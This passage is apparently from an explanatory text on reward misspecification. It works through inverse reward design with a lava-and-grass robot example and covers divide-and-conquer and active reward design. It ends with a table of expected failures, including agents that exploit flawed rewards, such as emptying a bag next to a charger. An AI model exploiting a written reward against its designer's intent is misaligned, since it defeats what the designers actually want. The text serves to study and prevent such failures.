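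$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\big]\Big).$$

Here $w^*$ contains the weights of the intended reward, $\tilde{w}$ those of the written one, and $\tilde{M}$ is the training environment. $\phi(\xi)$ counts the features of a route $\xi$, such as the squares of grass and lava on it, and $\pi$ gives the routes that the robot takes under the written reward. The number $\beta$ describes how good Alice is at designing rewards. At $\beta = 0$, she picks one at random. Bayes' rule turns this around:

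$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w).$$

$\tilde{\phi}$ is the average of the feature counts over the robot's training routes. $\tilde{Z}(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written.

Suppose the robot initially gives a 20% chance that Alice minds lava. She could have written a reward with or without a lava penalty, and she wrote one without. The direct route crosses lava, so she loses 10 points on it if she minds lava and none if she doesn't. She loses 4 points on the detour either way, and $\beta$ is 1.

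If the training maps have no lava, both possible rewards produce the same routes. Alice is equally likely to leave out the penalty whether she minds lava or not, so the probability that she minds stays at 20%. If the training maps do have lava, an Alice who minds has only a $1/(1+e^{6}) \approx 0.2\%$ chance of leaving out the penalty, compared with $1/(1+e^{-4}) \approx 98\%$ for an Alice who doesn't. If she leaves it out, the probability that she minds falls below 0.1%.

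A robot that knows its reward is uncertain may still cross the lava. At 20%, the direct route loses 2 points on average, so a robot that minimizes its expected loss would take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst plausible reward, under which the direct route loses 10 points and the detour 4. But such a robot also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a pot of gold.

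In the experiments, the training maps had no lava, but 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. The method also worked when the robots received only raw measurements, with no separate feature for lava. All methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every square as grass, dirt or target. The maps were small and the rewards were weighted sums of features, so the experiments don't show that the method works in a real house.

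The method also depends on knowing which levels the author had in mind, and a broad generator makes this harder to know. Suppose Alice wrote her reward while looking at an early version of the maps without lava, and a colleague later added lava to the generator. If the robot treats the new maps as ones she considered, it will assign a probability of more than 99.9% to her not minding lava. $\tilde{M}$ should therefore contain the levels that the author considered, which may be far fewer than the levels the agent trained on.

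(*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes a different assumption, that for any given true reward, the written reward is independent of the environment. Under that assumption, knowing the environment would not change how to interpret what the author wrote.)

### Writing one reward per environment

The designer can make sure that each environment gets some attention by writing a separate reward for it. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* combines these separate rewards $\tilde{\theta}_i$, written for environments $M_i$, into an estimate of the intended reward $\theta$. It assumes that the designer writes each one independently of the others, so the probabilities multiply:

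$$P(\theta \mid \tilde{\theta}_{1:N}, M_{1:N}) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde{\theta}_i \mid \theta, M_i).$$

Alice could write one reward for a map with grass and dirt, and another for a map with dirt and lava. Together they cover both grass and lava, even though the first has no information about lava and the second has none about grass. Otherwise, she would have to find a single reward that works on all the maps.

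Treating the rewards as independent is a strong assumption if the same person writes them all. A designer who forgets in one house that the robot can empty its bag will probably forget it in the next. If each such reward triples the odds, under the formula, that the designer doesn't mind the emptying, ten of them multiply those odds by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, even though they all contain the same oversight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors by the designer to future work.

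They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be important. A single question about emptying the bag could correct all ten rewards if the robot's candidate rewards include one that penalizes emptying it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows the rewards the designer can write to differ from those the designer may want, so the candidates can be more detailed than anything the designer writes.

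### Expected failures

In the table below, a reward is right if it is correct on every level the agent will meet, including levels outside training. If a designer broadens the training before checking the reward, a robot with a wrong reward moves from the lower left cell to the lower right. Its score on new levels may still rise, because that score uses the same wrong reward.

| | Narrow distribution | Broad distribution |
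|---|---|---|
| **Right reward** | Goal misgeneralization: the agent follows a cue that predicted the reward in training, like the mouse that runs to the empty corner. | Failures on whatever stayed constant or was very rare in training, like the XLand agents in the chasm. |
| **Wrong reward** | The flaw may stay hidden until deployment, like the missing lava penalty, or the agent may learn an exploit that works only in familiar places, like emptying the bag next to the charger. | The agent exploits the reward skillfully almost everywhere, like the robot that looks for tiles in every new house. |
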